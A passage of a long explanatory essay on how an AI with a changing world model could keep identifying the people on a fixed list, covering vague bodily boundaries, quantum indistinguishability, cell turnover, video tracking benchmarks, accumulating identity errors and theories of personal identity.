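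Unger chose the second option, for people as well as clouds, and accepted that we then can't name anyone. An AI that agreed with him would conclude that its list refers to nobody. Other philosophers accept that there are millions of people where we count one. *Too Many Cats* (Jones 2010) applies the puzzle to thinkers too, so there would be millions of thinkers in Ana's chair. Hud Hudson pointed out the odd consequences that when one of them raises an arm, all the others have to, so at most one seems to be acting freely, and that a father could never speak privately to just one of his sons.

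David Lewis replied that the candidates are many but "almost one". We often count nearly identical things as one, and two of Ana's candidates differ by at most 1,000 cells in 28 trillion, or one part in 28 billion. But the same puzzle arises when the candidates differ a lot. If it is unclear whether a garage is part of Fred's house, the house with the garage and the house without it are far from identical, but Fred still has one house. C. S. Sutton suggested using function instead, counting two overlapping things as two only if they play different roles.

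Another reply comes from supervaluation, a theory of vague words. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. Each acceptable boundary for "Ana" selects exactly one candidate, so "there is one person in the chair" is definitely true. "This flake of skin is part of Ana" is true on some boundaries and false on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Lewis compared this to owing someone a horse without owing any particular horse. According to López de Sa (2014), in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, Lewis also endorsed this reply and thought the two replies supported each other.

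Critics ask what guarantees that each boundary selects only one candidate. Defenders answer that the meaning of words like "cloud" guarantees it, even if nobody can state the rule exactly. That may be enough for people who already speak the language, but an AI whose model contains only cells has no such word, so somebody has to state the rule for it.

Peter van Inwagen held that particles form a larger object only when that object is alive. On his view there are people and cats but no clouds, and a loose skin cell can be part of Ana to a degree, say 0.7. Hudson objected that degrees make the problem worse, because each doubtful cell now has infinitely many possible degrees instead of two options. Van Inwagen answers that the rival objects, such as an Ana with that cell at 0.6, don't exist. His view would cause a problem for a list that includes cryonics patients, because if they aren't alive,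 their entries have no object in the freezer to refer to.

Mark Johnston and E. J. Lowe deny that a cloud is any of the collections of droplets. The droplets constitute the cloud, but it could survive losing half of them, and a collection couldn't. This reply suits a list of people best, because the compilers meant Ana, not a collection of cells. Lewis objected that the puzzle then returns for the collections. That matters less here, since nobody proposes to give a share to a collection of cells.

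### Particles without labels

The next ontology shift might replace cells with particles. With cells, the AI could in principle give every one a number and store the numbers. It can't do the same with electrons. In quantum mechanics, the state of two electrons, one in condition $\alpha$ and one in condition $\beta$, has the form

$$\psi(x_1,x_2)=\frac{\alpha(x_1)\beta(x_2)-\beta(x_1)\alpha(x_2)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

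where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positions. Exchanging $x_1$ and $x_2$ only reverses the sign of $\psi$. Probabilities depend on $|\psi|^2$, so they stay the same. The subscript 1 appears with $\alpha$ in one term and with $\beta$ in the other, so it doesn't pick out the electron in condition $\alpha$.

The lack of labels also changes how physicists count possibilities. If ten particles of the same kind had identities, they could fill ten different states in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways, but quantum theory counts these as one. As *Quantum Mechanics* (2026) explains, exchanging two of the particles doesn't create a new possibility, so the count for $N$ particles falls by a factor of $N!$. Similarly, after a deposit into a bank account, it makes no sense to ask which of the euros are the new ones.

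There is still no agreement on what this means for the nature of particles. On what philosophers call the Received View, particles of the same kind are not individuals. Dieks rejects that view in *Particles, Statistics and Identity in Quantum Theory*. According to *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality* (2025), he holds that particles become distinguishable in some experiments, where physicists identify them by their states and not by subscripts. In *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts*, Goyal (2026) points out that physicists do follow single particles along the tracks in a bubble chamber. He proposes that well-isolated particles are actual parts of a system, while the two electrons in a helium atom exist only potentially until something separates them.

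The list can be written without choosing between these views, because none of them gives an electron a mark that a scan of Ana could have recorded. Most of her electrons also share a joint state with others, as in the helium atom. The AI therefore can't store her as a set of named particles, but it can store a region of space at noon on 1 July 2026, along with the kinds of atoms in it and how they are joined. Yudkowsky's *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* reaches a similar conclusion. The entry needs the place as well as the arrangement, because an exact duplicate would have the same arrangement.

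Describing matter by region also separates Ana's from Ben's. Strictly, the exchange rule covers every electron in the universe, but *Quantum Mechanics* shows that applying it blindly to distant electrons gives an experimenter on Earth probabilities that don't add up to 1. In practice, as Goyal describes, physicists apply the rule only where the particles' states overlap. The states of electrons in two separate bodies hardly overlap, so "the electrons in this region" is a usable description, while "these electrons" isn't. The region's edge is as vague as before, and now includes the water evaporating from Ana's skin.

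### When the choice matters

The exact boundary of Ana's body hardly matters for working out what she wants. The doubtful cells are mostly in her skin and gut, rather than among the roughly 170 billion cells in her brain. The AI also has to model everything that affects her brain, including hormones, hunger and the temperature of the room, whether or not it counts as part of her. It could extrapolate her wishes once with the smallest acceptable body and once with the largest. If the results agree, it can ignore the boundary. This borrows the idea of supervaluation without checking $10^{301}$ cases, although agreement at the two extremes doesn't strictly prove agreement in between.

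The boundary matters a great deal if the AI counts candidate bodies. Suppose it gives each one an equal share, and Ana has 1,000 doubtful cells, Ben 1,001 and Carl 1,010. Each doubtful cell can be included or left out, so each extra one doubles the number of candidates, and the three people's shares are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 1,024. Carl gets 99.7% of the total because he had ten more skin cells coming loose at noon than Ana did. Oesterheld's sum over every region has the same defect.

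The remedy is to fix the total for each entry. If candidate $c$ for Ana's entry has weight $w_c$ and wishes $V_c$, the AI uses

$$V_{\text{Ana}}=\sum_c w_c V_c,\qquad \sum_c w_c=1$$

The weights matter only when the candidates want different things. In that case, somebody has to choose the weights, and the AI should treat the entry as doubtful. The formula also assumes that the AI has already sorted the candidates by person. Grouping bodies that overlap almost completely works for Ana, Ben and Carl, but not for everyone.

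### Conjoined twins

Suppose Dina and Eva are conjoined twins with two heads and one body from the chest down. They share 24 trillion cells, including blood that circulates through both, and each has 3 trillion of her own, so the whole body has 30 trillion. Dina's body and Eva's body then have 27 trillion cells each. About 89% of the cells in each twin's body are also in the other's, and each twin's body contains 90% of the cells in the whole body.

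An AI that merged any two bodies with more than 80% in common would count the conjoined twins as one person. An AI that assumed no two people can overlap much would do the same. Supervaluationists need a rule like this to count only one cloud where many overlapping candidates exist. On van Inwagen's view, the answer depends on whether there is one life or two, which is hardly easier to settle. Raising the threshold to 99% would separate the twins, but it would also count the whole body as a third person. Quine gave a similar example of a mountain with two peaks, which might be one mountain or two but is certainly not three.

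The miscount would change everyone's share. If the twins are on a list with Ana, Ben and Carl, they should get two fifths of the total between them. They would get a quarter if the AI counted them as one person, and half if it counted them as three.

Sutton's idea of counting by function gives the right number, since the two brains do different things. For a list of people whose wishes matter, "one brain, one person" is a reasonable version of it. But some twins are joined at the head and share brain tissue, so the number of brains is unclear. The list already has two entries for them, because its compilers met two people, so the AI only has to work out which wishes go with which entry. The twins' records should therefore include something that separates them, such as answers each gave to questions the other couldn't hear. If the AI still can't tell whose wish is whose, swapping their wishes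 does no more harm than swapping Ben and Carl. Wishes that both twins have should count twice.

### What the list has already decided

Arbital uses chimpanzees to argue that redefining "person" in terms of its parts decides who matters. The article suggests separating the formal task of finding ordinary cases in the new model from the task of deciding edge cases. A fixed list achieves much of this separation, because its compilers have already judged who counts, and others can read their decisions and object.

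Each entry on the list still requires a similar judgment. Suppose Ana smokes and wishes she didn't, and that, to simplify crudely, her craving depends on deep regions of her brain and her wish to quit depends on her cortex. An AI that identified Ana with her cortex would conclude that she wants to quit, while one that identified her with her whole brain would conclude that she is conflicted. The smallest and largest acceptable bodies therefore lead to different conclusions about what she wants, and no fact about cells determines which body is Ana. The same choice determines whether an entry still refers to anyone after an injury destroys most of the person's cortex.

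The compilers could reduce the problem by stating in every entry that, by default, the person includes the whole living brain and the body that sustains it. Whether Ana would keep her craving would then depend on the extrapolation of what she would want after more thought, and the AI couldn't remove the craving before that by drawing a tighter boundary. This default is also a value judgment. Someone who regards their addiction as not part of themselves might reasonably want a narrower boundary, and could say so in their own entry.

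## Following a person while their cells are replaced

Once the AI has decided which cells were Ana's at noon on 1 July 2026, it has to connect that body with a woman alive in, say, 2031. It could use the evidence available in 2031 to work out what Ana was like on the anchor date, and act on the wishes she had then. Or it could follow her forward through those five years and act on the wishes she has in 2031.

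Reconstruction is limited by lost information. All of Ana's red blood cells from the anchor date were gone by about the end of October 2026, and so was any passing thought that left no trace in her memory. Some tissues preserve more information. *Analysis of 14C, 13C and Aspartic Acid Racemization in Teeth and Bones* describes how forensic scientists estimated the birth years of unidentified dead people from the carbon in their tooth crowns, with an average error of 1.2 years for the nine people whom investigators later identified. But an AI can use a tooth this way only if it knows whose tooth to examine. The best evidence about Ana's brain in 2026 is her brain in 2031, so an AI reconstructing her still has to know which living person she became.

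Errors accumulate when the AI follows a person over time. If it confuses Ben with Carl once in 2027, every later step starts from the wrong man. Following people also requires a record of where they are, and many of the 8.3 billion would refuse to let anyone keep one. Its advantage is that people can change their minds. Under reconstruction, nothing Ana decides after the anchor date counts, but the AI also gains nothing by pressuring her after that date.

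The AI needs a tracing rule to identify which thing at a later time is the same person as a given thing at an earlier time. The rule has to work for a body that keeps replacing its parts.

### How fast a body replaces its cells

Sender and Milo (2021), in *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, used the number, mass and lifespan of every major type of cell to estimate that a person replaces about 330 billion cells a day, roughly 1% of the total. Close to 90% of the replaced cells are blood cells. Together, the replaced cells weigh 80 grams a day, give or take 20. Blood and the lining of the gut each account for about 40% of that mass, because a gut cell is much heavier than a blood cell.

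In 100 days, a body replaces most of its red blood cells and replaces its gut lining many times over, but it replaces very little of its muscle, fat and brain. Fischetti, in Scientific American, calls the 30 trillion new cells a body makes in 80 to 100 days "the equivalent of a new you", which is misleading if the aim is to find someone again.

To measure cell replacement in slower tissues, researchers use carbon-14 from nuclear weapons tests. *Carbon turnover in the water-soluble protein of the adult human lens* explains that above-ground tests doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air between the mid-1950s and the test ban treaty of 1963, and that the level has fallen ever since. Plants absorb this carbon, and people take it in through food. A cell's DNA takes in significant new carbon only when the cell divides, so the carbon-14 in its DNA shows roughly when the cell formed. Kirsty Spalding,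 Jonas Frisén and colleagues developed this method for dating human cells. If someone born in 1940 has extra carbon-14 in the DNA of their heart muscle, some of those cells must have formed after the tests began.

Olaf Bergmann and colleagues applied the method to 12 hearts and found that adults replace about 1% of their heart muscle cells a year. *Model organisms at the heart of regeneration* reports that the rate falls to 0.45% by age 75, so more than half of the cells last a lifetime. These figures may be too high, because a heart cell can copy its DNA without dividing, which also brings in new carbon. Bergmann's group corrected for this, according to *Hybrid Mathematical Model of Cardiomyocyte Turnover in the Adult Human Heart*, but the correction may be incomplete. *Mechanisms and Therapeutic Potential of Human Cardiomyocyte Proliferation* describes a study that counted dividing cells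 in 40 hearts under a microscope and estimated a turnover of only about 0.04% after age 40.

*Radiocarbon Tracers in Toxicology and Medicine* gives results for other tissues. The body replaces its fat cells about every ten years. It replaces 1–2% of the insulin-producing cells in the pancreas each year in early adulthood and stops replacing them after age 30. The gut lining lasts less than a week, but antibody-producing cells in the intestine can last for decades. In people born before 1955, the DNA of neurons contained no carbon from the tests, so those neurons had formed before the tests and had not been replaced since.

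That finding holds for the cortex, but perhaps not for the whole brain. *Evidence for postnatal neurogenesis in the human amygdala* dated cells from five people aged 44 to 86 and found signs that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, adds some neurons after birth. Researchers still dispute whether the hippocampus, which is needed to form memories, adds neurons in adulthood.

The table shows roughly what share of the cells remains after a given time, assuming that red cells and gut cells die at a fixed age and that the body replaces fat and heart cells at random. With random replacement, a share $e^{-t/L}$ survives for $t$ years when the average lifespan is $L$.

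| Cells | After a day | After a year | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells (about 120 days) | 99% | none | none |
| Gut lining (under a week) | at most 86% | none | none |
| Fat cells (about 10 years) | 99.97% | 90% | 14% |
| Heart muscle (0.04–1% a year) | over 99.99% | 99% or more | 82–99% |
| Neurons of the cortex | nearly all | nearly all | nearly all |

A cell that survives does not keep all its molecules. A fat cell lasts ten years, but the fat inside it lasts about a year and a half. *The Distribution of Cellular Turnover in the Human Body* (2021) reports that heart and brain cells also keep exchanging their components. A neuron's DNA is unusual in keeping nearly all of its carbon for life. An AI that looked in 2046 for the molecules that made up Ana in 2026 would find little of her besides remnants such as this DNA.

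### A chain of short steps

Comparing a person's records from two distant dates works badly even when the records are good. A newborn on the list who weighs about 3.5 kg may weigh 70 kg twenty years later, in which case at least 95% of the adult's matter would not have been in the baby. The face, voice and memories would also be new. If the compilers had mapped every neuron in the baby's cortex, the AI could look for those neurons in 2046, but nobody can make such a map.

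Comparing yesterday's body with today's is much easier, because about 99% of the red cells and nearly all the rest of the body are the same. The AI can therefore use a strict rule for each short step. Today's body continues yesterday's if it contains most of the same matter in much the same arrangement, and no other body does. The AI counts two bodies as the same person if an unbroken chain of such steps connects them. Ana has none of the same red cells on 1 December as she had on 1 July, but on each day in between, about 99% of her red cells are the same as the day before.

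A day is too long a step for location, because Ana can cross a continent in that time. If she walks at 1.4 metres per second and takes up half a metre in the direction she is walking, she moves 7 cm in a twentieth of a second. The spaces she occupies before and after then overlap by 43 cm out of a total of 57 cm, or 75%. After a full second they don't overlap, and the AI has to predict where she went. On a plane, she and everyone else in the cabin move more than ten metres in a twentieth of a second, but a prediction that includes the plane's motion places her in the correct seat.

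### The Ship of Theseus

The chain gives a definite answer to the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time until no originals are left. If the ship has 1,000 planks and they replace one a day, each day's ship keeps 999 planks from the day before, in the same places. The chain therefore links the first ship to the last, so they are the same ship.

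Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by imagining that someone saves the old planks and builds a second ship from them. An AI that compared only the first day with the last would choose the second ship, which has all the original planks. An AI that followed the chain would choose the repaired ship, because for nearly three years the old planks were a growing pile in someone's yard, without the arrangement of a ship. Likewise, if someone collected every cell that Ana shed over twenty years and assembled a body out of them, Ana would still be the woman who had lived through those years. The answer would be less clear if someone moved half the planks to a new hull in a single day, since both ships would then be equally good candidates for the original.

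Gradual replacement by a different material is a harder case for the chain. Suppose surgeons swap the roughly 170 billion cells in Ana's brain for electronic devices that respond to signals in the same way. Over twenty years, they would replace about 23 million cells a day, or 0.014% of the total. The body replaces a far larger share of its red blood cells every day, so a rule that tolerates ordinary blood turnover would accept every step of the operation. The AI would conclude that a person with an entirely electronic brain was Ana, and many people would agree. But the same rule would also accept each step if the surgeons used grains of sand, even though no person would be left at the end.

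Each step therefore has to preserve more than matter. The AI could also require that the brain keep working in much the same way, so that memories and intentions carry over, which philosophers call psychological continuity. This excludes the sand and leaves the electronic brain undecided. The AI could be stricter about tissues that don't normally change, and stop and ask if any cortical neurons are replaced. Limiting the total change since the anchor date wouldn't work, because a baby changes more growing up than most adults ever will.

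A rule for following a person must also allow for sudden losses. A leg makes up about a sixth of a person's body weight, and an amputation removes it within an hour. If the rule treated all matter equally, the amputation would count as a much bigger break than twenty years of brain surgery. Giving the brain most of the weight in the comparison solves this, and it fits the default in which each entry includes the whole living brain and the body that sustains it.

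### Following a region of matter

An AI that models the world as particles can't follow Ana by following her particles. Electrons can't be told apart, and the atoms that leave her body in breath, sweat and urine soon mix with everything else. After twenty years, most of the atoms she contained on the anchor date will be in the air, the sea, the soil and other people, so an AI that followed them would no longer be consulting Ana.

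The AI needs to follow a region of space that moves with the matter in it. A fixed region would lose Ana when she got up from her chair, and because the Earth moves around the Sun at 30 km a second, a region fixed relative to the Sun would be 30 km away from her one second later. Chemical bonds hold her molecules together, and her cells stick to one another, so when her shoulder moves, the rest of her comes too. At each step, the AI can look for the connected body of bound matter that contains most of what was in the previous region, and draw the new region around it. Particles can enter and leave, as long as the bound body as a whole continues.

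This also works when two people hug. No bonds run from one person's skin to the other's, so the AI still finds two bodies. If Ana was pregnant on the anchor date and gave birth in September, one connected body became two, and her entry follows the part with her brain. The baby, born after the anchor date, isn't on the list.

*Pointing to a Flower* suggests a more general way to choose the region, which is to pick the boundary that leaks the least information about what was inside it at the start. Suppose that the AI considers two regions that both start around Ana at noon, one that moves with her and one that stays at her chair. Her appearance, voice and warmth affect the rest of the world, but the exact positions of the cells inside her hardly affect it at all, so a region that moves with her keeps that detail inside. If the region stays at the chair, her body is soon outside it, with its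 cells still arranged much as they were at noon. The outside world then contains an enormous amount of information about what the region held at the start.

The AI doesn't have to know what cells or bonds are to use this test, so the same test could be used after another ontology shift. The test also tolerates cell turnover, because a new skin cell takes its place in an existing arrangement. Shed skin carries Ana's genome out of whichever region the AI considers, so it doesn't affect the comparison much. The essay describes the test only informally, though, and doesn't try it on a simulated flower. The test would also accept Ana minus one particular cell, which is harmless if the AI groups nearly identical bodies into one entry.

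### How computers track people in video

An AI will rarely have a complete record of where everyone was at every moment. It will have scattered observations, and it will have to decide which of them show the same person. Researchers in computer vision work on a smaller version of this problem, called multi-object tracking, in which a program has to label each person in a video consistently from frame to frame. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, describe the most common design. A detector draws a box around each person in each frame, and the program joins the boxes into tracks. With one step added to exclude impossible matches, the procedure is:

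1. Predict where each tracked person will be in the next frame. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which assumes that people keep moving at the same speed and corrects its estimate after each observation.
2. Exclude matches that are physically impossible, such as one person in two places at once, or a person who would have had to travel too far in the time available.
3. Score each remaining pair of a track and a new box. The usual score is the area in which the predicted box and the new box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Many programs also compare appearance.
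4. Assign tracks to boxes one to one, choosing the combination with the best total score.
5. Open a tentative track for any box left over, and confirm it once it has lasted for several frames. Keep looking for a track that has lost its person, and close it after a set number of frames.

The one-to-one assignment matters most for people like Ben and Carl. Suppose Ben's track scores 0.60 with box 1 and 0.55 with box 2, and Carl's scores 0.58 with box 1 and 0.10 with box 2. Matching each track to its highest-scoring box would make Ben's and Carl's entries both point to the man in box 1. Matching Ben first would leave Carl with box 2, for a total score of 0.70. The highest total, 1.13, comes from matching Ben to box 2 and Carl to box 1.

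An AI with a list of people to follow should exclude impossible matches and only lower the score of unlikely ones. *Detection Is Not the Finish Line* (2026) tracked people across several cameras and found that matching by appearance became reliable once the program refused to join two tracks that were present at the same time. Appearance can't distinguish people in similar clothes, but seeing them at the same time can. *ARC-SORT* (2026) used the uncertainty of each track's predicted motion to reject matches outright in sports videos, and its results became much worse. The two findings are compatible because a person can't be in two places at once, while an unexpected change of direction is only unlikely.

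The AI would also have to change the last step. The list is closed, so a new track never adds an entry, but the AI still has to track people who aren't on the list. Otherwise, when Ana dies, her entry might pass to a new neighbor whom no other track follows. The AI should close an entry only on evidence of death, so that someone who spends two years alone on a boat stays on the list.

### What dancers show about appearance and motion

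*DanceTrack* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 100 videos, mostly of group dances, for testing tracking programs on people who look alike. The dancers wear similar or identical clothes, change places often and hide one another from the camera. The main score, HOTA, runs up to 100 and combines detection (finding the people) with association (giving the same person the same label throughout).

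To find out which part was difficult, they gave programs the exact box around every person in every frame, so that only the matching could go wrong. They did the same with MOT17, an older collection in which people mostly look different from one another and move in regular patterns.

| What the program used for matching | MOT17 | DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between frames | 98.1 | 72.8 |
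| Overlap and predicted motion | 96.4 | 69.4 |
| Appearance | 93.3 | 68.0 |
| All three | 95.0 | 59.7 |

Adding appearance made the program worse because it confidently mismatched dancers who looked the same. Adding motion prediction didn't help either, because it assumed constant speed and dancers keep changing theirs. With an ordinary detector in place of the perfect boxes, predicting motion did help. Overlap alone scored 44.7, constant-speed prediction scored 47.8, and a neural network that had learned how dancers move scored 51.6.

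Programs have improved a great deal since then. The table gives three systems' scores on the DanceTrack test videos. SORT is a simple program that uses only predicted motion and overlap. PLANET is the system in *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026). The system in *LiAM-SAM* (Francisco, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) is built on a general model for outlining objects in video.

| System | HOTA | Detection | Association |
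|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 47.9 | 72.0 | 31.2 |
| PLANET | 72.1 | 81.4 | 63.9 |
| LiAM-SAM | 79.6 | 87.3 | 72.6 |

Most of the gain is in association. Better detectors account for part of the gain in detection, but when Francisco and colleagues ran their system with the same detector as several earlier programs, it scored 76.5. The best of those programs scored 69.9, even though its detection score was one point higher.

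The system's most useful component handles overlaps between dancers. Adding it to different versions of the system reduced changes in dancers' labels by 88–95%. It compares the paths of two overlapping tracks over a short period to decide whether they are two people or one person tracked twice. If they are two people, the system estimates which track has become less reliable and temporarily stops storing that dancer's appearance, so the confusion doesn't corrupt the record it uses later. An AI updating Ana's entry while she is in a crowd of similar people should take the same precaution.

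Appearance was still useful after someone went out of sight. Remembering how each dancer had looked at various reliable moments cut label changes by 15% on its own. PLANET did better when it estimated each dancer's position in three dimensions and when it remembered further back, and the longer memory helped more when the program had those positions. This suggests using motion and position while people are in view, especially when they touch or cross, and appearance to find them again after a gap. For Ben and Carl, appearance would be of little help even after a gap, so the AI would need something like a fingerprint.

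Dance videos are a narrow test because, as *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) points out, they don't cover varied lighting, different kinds of sensors or several camera angles. An AI with a detailed model of human bodies would also have much better evidence than a camera image. But on DanceTrack's 25 validation videos, the full LiAM-SAM system still changed a dancer's label 1,416 times. If those videos are typical of the collection, averaging about ten dancers and 53 seconds, that is one change per dancer about every nine seconds. Some of those changes gave a dancer a new label rather than another dancer's, but a program that followed people through their lives with anything like that error rate would lose track of them all within minutes.

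### How small errors add up

Suppose that the AI makes one link per person per day, and that each link has a one-in-a-billion chance of an identity swap. Ten years contain 3,652 links. If $N$ is the number of people, $n$ the number of links and $p$ the risk per link, the expected number of people whose entries have gone wrong is

$$N\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] \approx Nnp = 8.3\times10^9 \times 3{,}652 \times 10^{-9} \approx 30{,}000$$

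With a risk of one in a million per link, the figure would be 30 million, and with one in a trillion it would be 30. Shorter steps reduce the total risk only if the risk per link falls faster than the number of links grows. A chain with 20 links a second has 6.3 billion links per person in ten years, so to match the daily chain, its risk per link must be below about one in $10^{15}$. Most of those links are far safer than that, since nobody is likely to confuse Ana with someone else while she is asleep in a locked room.

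The danger is concentrated in a few people and a few moments. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a living identical twin and that all the swaps happen among twins. Each twin then has about a 0.4% chance of a wrong entry after ten years, and everyone else has none. Ben and Carl might be worse off still. If they share a house, wear each other's clothes and give the AI a 1% chance of swapping them each day, the chance that their entries are the wrong way round after $n$ days is

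$$\frac{1-(1-2p)^n}{2}$$

because a second swap undoes the first. After a year this is 49.97%, so the chain no longer gives the AI any information about which brother is which. Nor could the AI detect this from the chain itself, in which every link looked 99% reliable.

The AI can limit the errors that build up by periodically checking its identifications against the anchor records, as it would after an ontology shift. If each daily link has a one-in-a-billion risk of error, about 3,000 new errors appear each year. If a yearly check catches 99% of them, about 300 will remain after ten years, even if it misses the same people every time. The check has to use evidence that the chain didn't use, and for Ben and Carl that evidence can't be their genomes.

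## People as information patterns: copies, splits and gaps

A further ontology shift could leave the AI without bodies as basic objects. Suppose it predicts Ana best by treating her as a running program. The program's stored state holds her memories, aims and habits, and a rule updates that state as she sees and hears things. Her body is then the hardware. Tracing her through a chain of short bodily steps worked because a body is always in one place and exists continuously. A program can stop, restart or run on two machines at once, so the AI needs a tracing rule for those events.

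### Two rival tracing rules

Derek Parfit set out one candidate, psychological continuity, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each memory, intention, belief or trait that carries over directly connects a person today with a person yesterday. They are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. They are continuous if a chain of strong connections joins them. On the version Parfit discusses at most length, a later person is the same person as an earlier one if they are continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the earlier person in the same way.

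The main argument for this rule comes from imagined transplants. Sauchelli reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that many people believe that if surgeons moved their brain to another body and their mind went with it, they would have changed bodies. In the hardest case, division, Parfit imagines that surgeons put half of his brain into each of two brothers' bodies, and that both men wake up with his memories. They can't both be Parfit, because they are two different people. The last condition implies that he is neither, which sounds like death, although his relation to each man is as good as the one he would have had to a single survivor. Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival.

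The other candidate is animalism, which Eric Olson defended in *The Human Animal* (1997). Its best-known argument starts from the human animal sitting in Ana's chair. That animal has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Ana is something other than the animal, the chair holds two thinkers with the same thoughts, and Ana has no way to know which one she is. It is simpler to conclude that Ana is the animal, in which case she lasts as long as the organism does. Sauchelli cites an account by Guay and Pradeu in which the organism's persistence depends on the continuity of its internal organization, not on which parts it has.

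Animalism's hardest case is the argument for its rival. If surgeons moved only Ana's cerebrum, which holds her memories and personality, Olson accepts that she would stay behind with an empty skull, while someone else woke up convinced of being Ana. The two rules therefore give an AI different instructions:

| What happens to Ana | Successor under psychological continuity | Successor under animalism |
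|---|---|---|
| She lives normally for five years | The woman in her body | The woman in her body |
| Surgeons move her cerebrum to another body | The recipient | The body left behind |
| She permanently loses all mental life, but machines keep her body alive | Nobody | Her body |
| A machine scans and destroys her, then builds a replica | The replica, if a scan is the right kind of cause | Nobody |
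| She was a newborn on the anchor date | Unclear, since a newborn has few memories or aims to carry over | The child in the same body |

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 44% accepted or leaned toward a psychological view of personal identity, 19% toward a biological view, and 15% toward a further-fact view, on which identity depends on something beyond both mind and body. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter, about 40% thought the person dies and 35% thought they survive. So some respondents who favor a psychological view must doubt that the rebuilt person is the original.

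No rule has majority support that the compilers could cite, but they don't need one rule for everyone. Ana could state in her entry which rule she accepts, but infants can't, so the compilers would still have to choose a default for them. The bottom row of the table supports using the biological rule.

### What quantum physics rules out

In *Timeless Identity* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that physics removes one reason for doubting that people survive teletransportation. People often imagine an improved scanner that leaves the traveler unharmed on Earth while a replica appears on Mars. They conclude that the replica is a copy, so the ordinary machine must kill its users and build copies too. Yudkowsky says of the improved scanner, "There is no copy; there are two originals." He argues that having the original atoms cannot make the person on Earth the original, because identical particles have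 no individual identities.

Yudkowsky applies the same point to Parfit's Physical Spectrum, a series of cases in which scientists replace 1%, 50% or 99% of someone's cells with exact duplicates. Parfit used the series to ask at what percentage the person would cease to exist, and thought the question could be empty. Yudkowsky thinks it has an answer, and that the person survives every case because swapping identical atoms changes nothing. He suggests that the person continues through the pattern of synapses and the chain of causes that links each state of the brain to the next.

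As well as quantum physics, he uses a thought experiment. In *Identity Isn’t In Specific Atoms*, he imagines a world physically identical to ours in which every consciousness jumps to a random new brain every five minutes. Nobody could notice, because every brain would work exactly as before, including the parts that make people talk about being the same person over time. He concludes that whatever people mean by their continuity, it can't be something that could change without affecting anything they say.

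The argument refutes the rule of identifying people by their particular atoms, which the AI had already given up. It is a much weaker objection to animalism, because an organism's continuity doesn't depend on keeping particular atoms. It also doesn't give the AI a successor for Ana, because the bodies on Earth and Mars are as separate as Ana's and Ben's, and killing one would leave the other alive. One contributor to the discussion of *The Fuzzy Pattern Theory of Identity* finds it severely counterintuitive to treat accurate copies as the same person, when they could equally be near-twins who will diverge from then on. This view is compatible with all of Yudkowsky's physics. The physics also concerns copies that are exact to the atom, whereas a real machine would probably record only the synapses and leave out details whose importance nobody knows.

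### Measuring individuality

An AI whose model contains only patterns also has to find out which patterns are individuals. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose a test that makes no use of cells or membranes. They define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. The test divides the world into a system, with state $S_n$ at step $n$, and its environment, with state $E_n$. It then measures how well each predicts the system's next state:

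$$A^*=I(S_{n+1};S_n),\qquad A=I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid E_n),\qquad nC=I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another, and the bar means that the variable after it is already known. Krakauer and colleagues call $A^*$ organismal individuality and $A$ colonial individuality. $nC$ measures how much the environment determines the system.

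The three differ in a small example. Suppose the system and the environment each have two states, $+1$ and $-1$, equally likely at the start, and the environment changes at random at every step.

| The system's next state | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its own present state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Copies the environment's present state | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Is $+1$ if the two present states match and $-1$ if they don't | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

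The system in the first row keeps its own information, as an organism does. The second only records its surroundings. In the third, neither the system nor the environment alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. Krakauer and colleagues associate this kind of dependence with microbes and other colonies.

The measure could help the AI recognize that Ana's pattern is an individual of some sort, but it could not pick out Ana, because Ben, Carl and billions of strangers would have much the same scores. It also allows individuals inside individuals, so the AI might find cells, households and companies as well as people. It doesn't mark where a person ends either, because $A^*$ and $A$ never fall when the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues say that a precise boundary would require a penalty for size, and they don't choose one.

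*A coarse-graining account of individuality* also points out that $n$ variables can be divided into system and environment in $2^n-2$ ways. For 300 variables that is about $2\times10^{90}$, so no computer could test them all. An earlier version of the theory, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), says that the right variables and time scale can't be known in advance. So the AI would do better to find a candidate for Ana using its anchor records, then use the measure to check that the candidate holds together as a system.

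Any measure of this kind fails on exact copies, because each copy's contents reveal everything about the other's. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, separates copies by asking what would happen if someone changed one of them. The paper describes two cellular automata (simple grid worlds) that have different rules but exactly the same history, including the same two copies of a pattern. Changing one copy would never affect the other in the first world, but eventually would in the second. Watching the history can't distinguish the two worlds, but an AI with a causal model can compute the effects of the hypothetical change.

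The test can show when Ana split. Any change to her state before the copying would show up in both successors, while a later change to one would not show up in the other, as long as the two had no contact. This gives a family tree with one branch before 2031 and two after. Doubrovinski likewise treats the Ship of Theseus as one ship that became two, and holds that the question of which is the original has no answer beyond this tree. The bodily chain, by contrast, led to the repaired ship. The AI can use the family tree to count Ana's successors, but the compilers still have to decide who inherits her entry.

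### Ana is copied

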